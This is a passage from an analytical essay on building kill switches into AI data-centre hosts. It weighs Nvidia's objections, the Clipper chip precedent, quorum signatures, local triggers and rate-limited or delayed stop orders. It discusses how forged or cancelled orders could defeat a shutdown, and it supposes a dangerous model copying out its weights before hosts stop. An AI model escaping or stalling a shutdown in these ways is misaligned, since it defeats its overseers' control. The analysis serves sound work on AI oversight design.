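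Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) rejects all kill switches in the company's chips and calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company argues that good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut a system down. It says a built-in kill switch would create such a weakness, and that the switch would be permanent and outside the user's control. Nvidia compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The company accepts features like remotely wiping a lost phone, because those are optional software that the owner controls.

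Nvidia has a commercial interest in this, since foreign customers may not buy chips that somebody in the United States can turn off. Its list of affected equipment, which includes medical scanners and air-traffic radar, is a good argument against a switch in every GPU but a weaker one against modules fitted only to large AI hosts. The main objection still stands. As a rough estimate, if there is a 1% chance each year that somebody obtains a valid order to stop all 10,000 hosts, the expected number of wrongful stops is 100 a year, as many as single-channel modules would cause through random faults. But these hosts would all stop at once, perhaps once a century, and possibly on a day when an enemy had chosen to do other damage too.

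Nvidia cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls but let the government recover the keys. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws in it, that it created central weaknesses, and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

Clipper is a better precedent for some of these dangers than for others. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published its best-known flaw, which let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. A similar flaw in a kill switch would cause a failure on demand, not a hostile takeover. Clipper also gave the government access to private conversations, whereas a kill switch doesn't need to read any data, and its design can be public. The loss of confidence is the closest parallel. Two government agencies each held half of every Clipper key,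 so neither could use a key alone, but that didn't reassure people who distrusted the government as a whole.

### Three replies and what they cost

Quorum control most directly answers the objection that there is a single point of failure. If a stop order needs three signatures out of five, stealing one key isn't enough to issue one. The Clipper experience suggests that the holders should answer to different governments or institutions. But quorum control makes stopping the system slower and less certain in an emergency. If each holder has a 90% chance of responding within ten minutes, the chance that fewer than three do is about 0.9%, which is 25 times the chance that a two-of-three module with 5% shared faults fails on demand. The holders would need staff on duty day and night. If that raised each holder's chance of responding in time to 99%, the chance of missing the quorum would fall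 to about 1 in 100,000, as long as one network failure couldn't cut off several holders.

Another reply is to remove the remote order and rely only on local triggers, such as the module's own sensors or a button or key at the site. A foreign hacker would then have no order to forge, but a regulator couldn't remotely stop a stolen host, or one whose operator refused to press the button. The module's sensors can't fill this gap, because they can't recognise a harmful task within a permitted load. Local triggers don't rule out a mass shutdown either, since every data centre in the Virginia events was acting on a local trigger.

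The damage from a forged order also depends on how many hosts it can stop. If each order can stop at most 100 hosts and the authoriser can issue one a minute, an attacker with valid keys would need 100 minutes to stop all 10,000, and somebody might notice and revoke the keys in that time. A legitimate shutdown would take just as long. Copying a model's weights out took about 13 minutes in the earlier example, so most of the hosts would still be running when the copy was complete. A larger quorum, say four signatures instead of three, could be allowed to lift the limit, but then an attacker with four keys could lift it too.

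Something also has to enforce the limit. Each module monitors only its own host, so it can't detect how many others have stopped. A central coordinator could keep count, but that would bring back the single point of failure. Alternatively, each module could wait for a random time of up to ten minutes before obeying a remote order. That needs no coordinator, spreads out the effect on the grid, and leaves time to cancel a mistaken order. But it also gives a dangerous model an average of five more minutes on each host, and an attacker who could forge the cancellation could block the stop entirely. The delay should apply only to remote orders, because a module that detects a drill coming through its housing has to act immediately.
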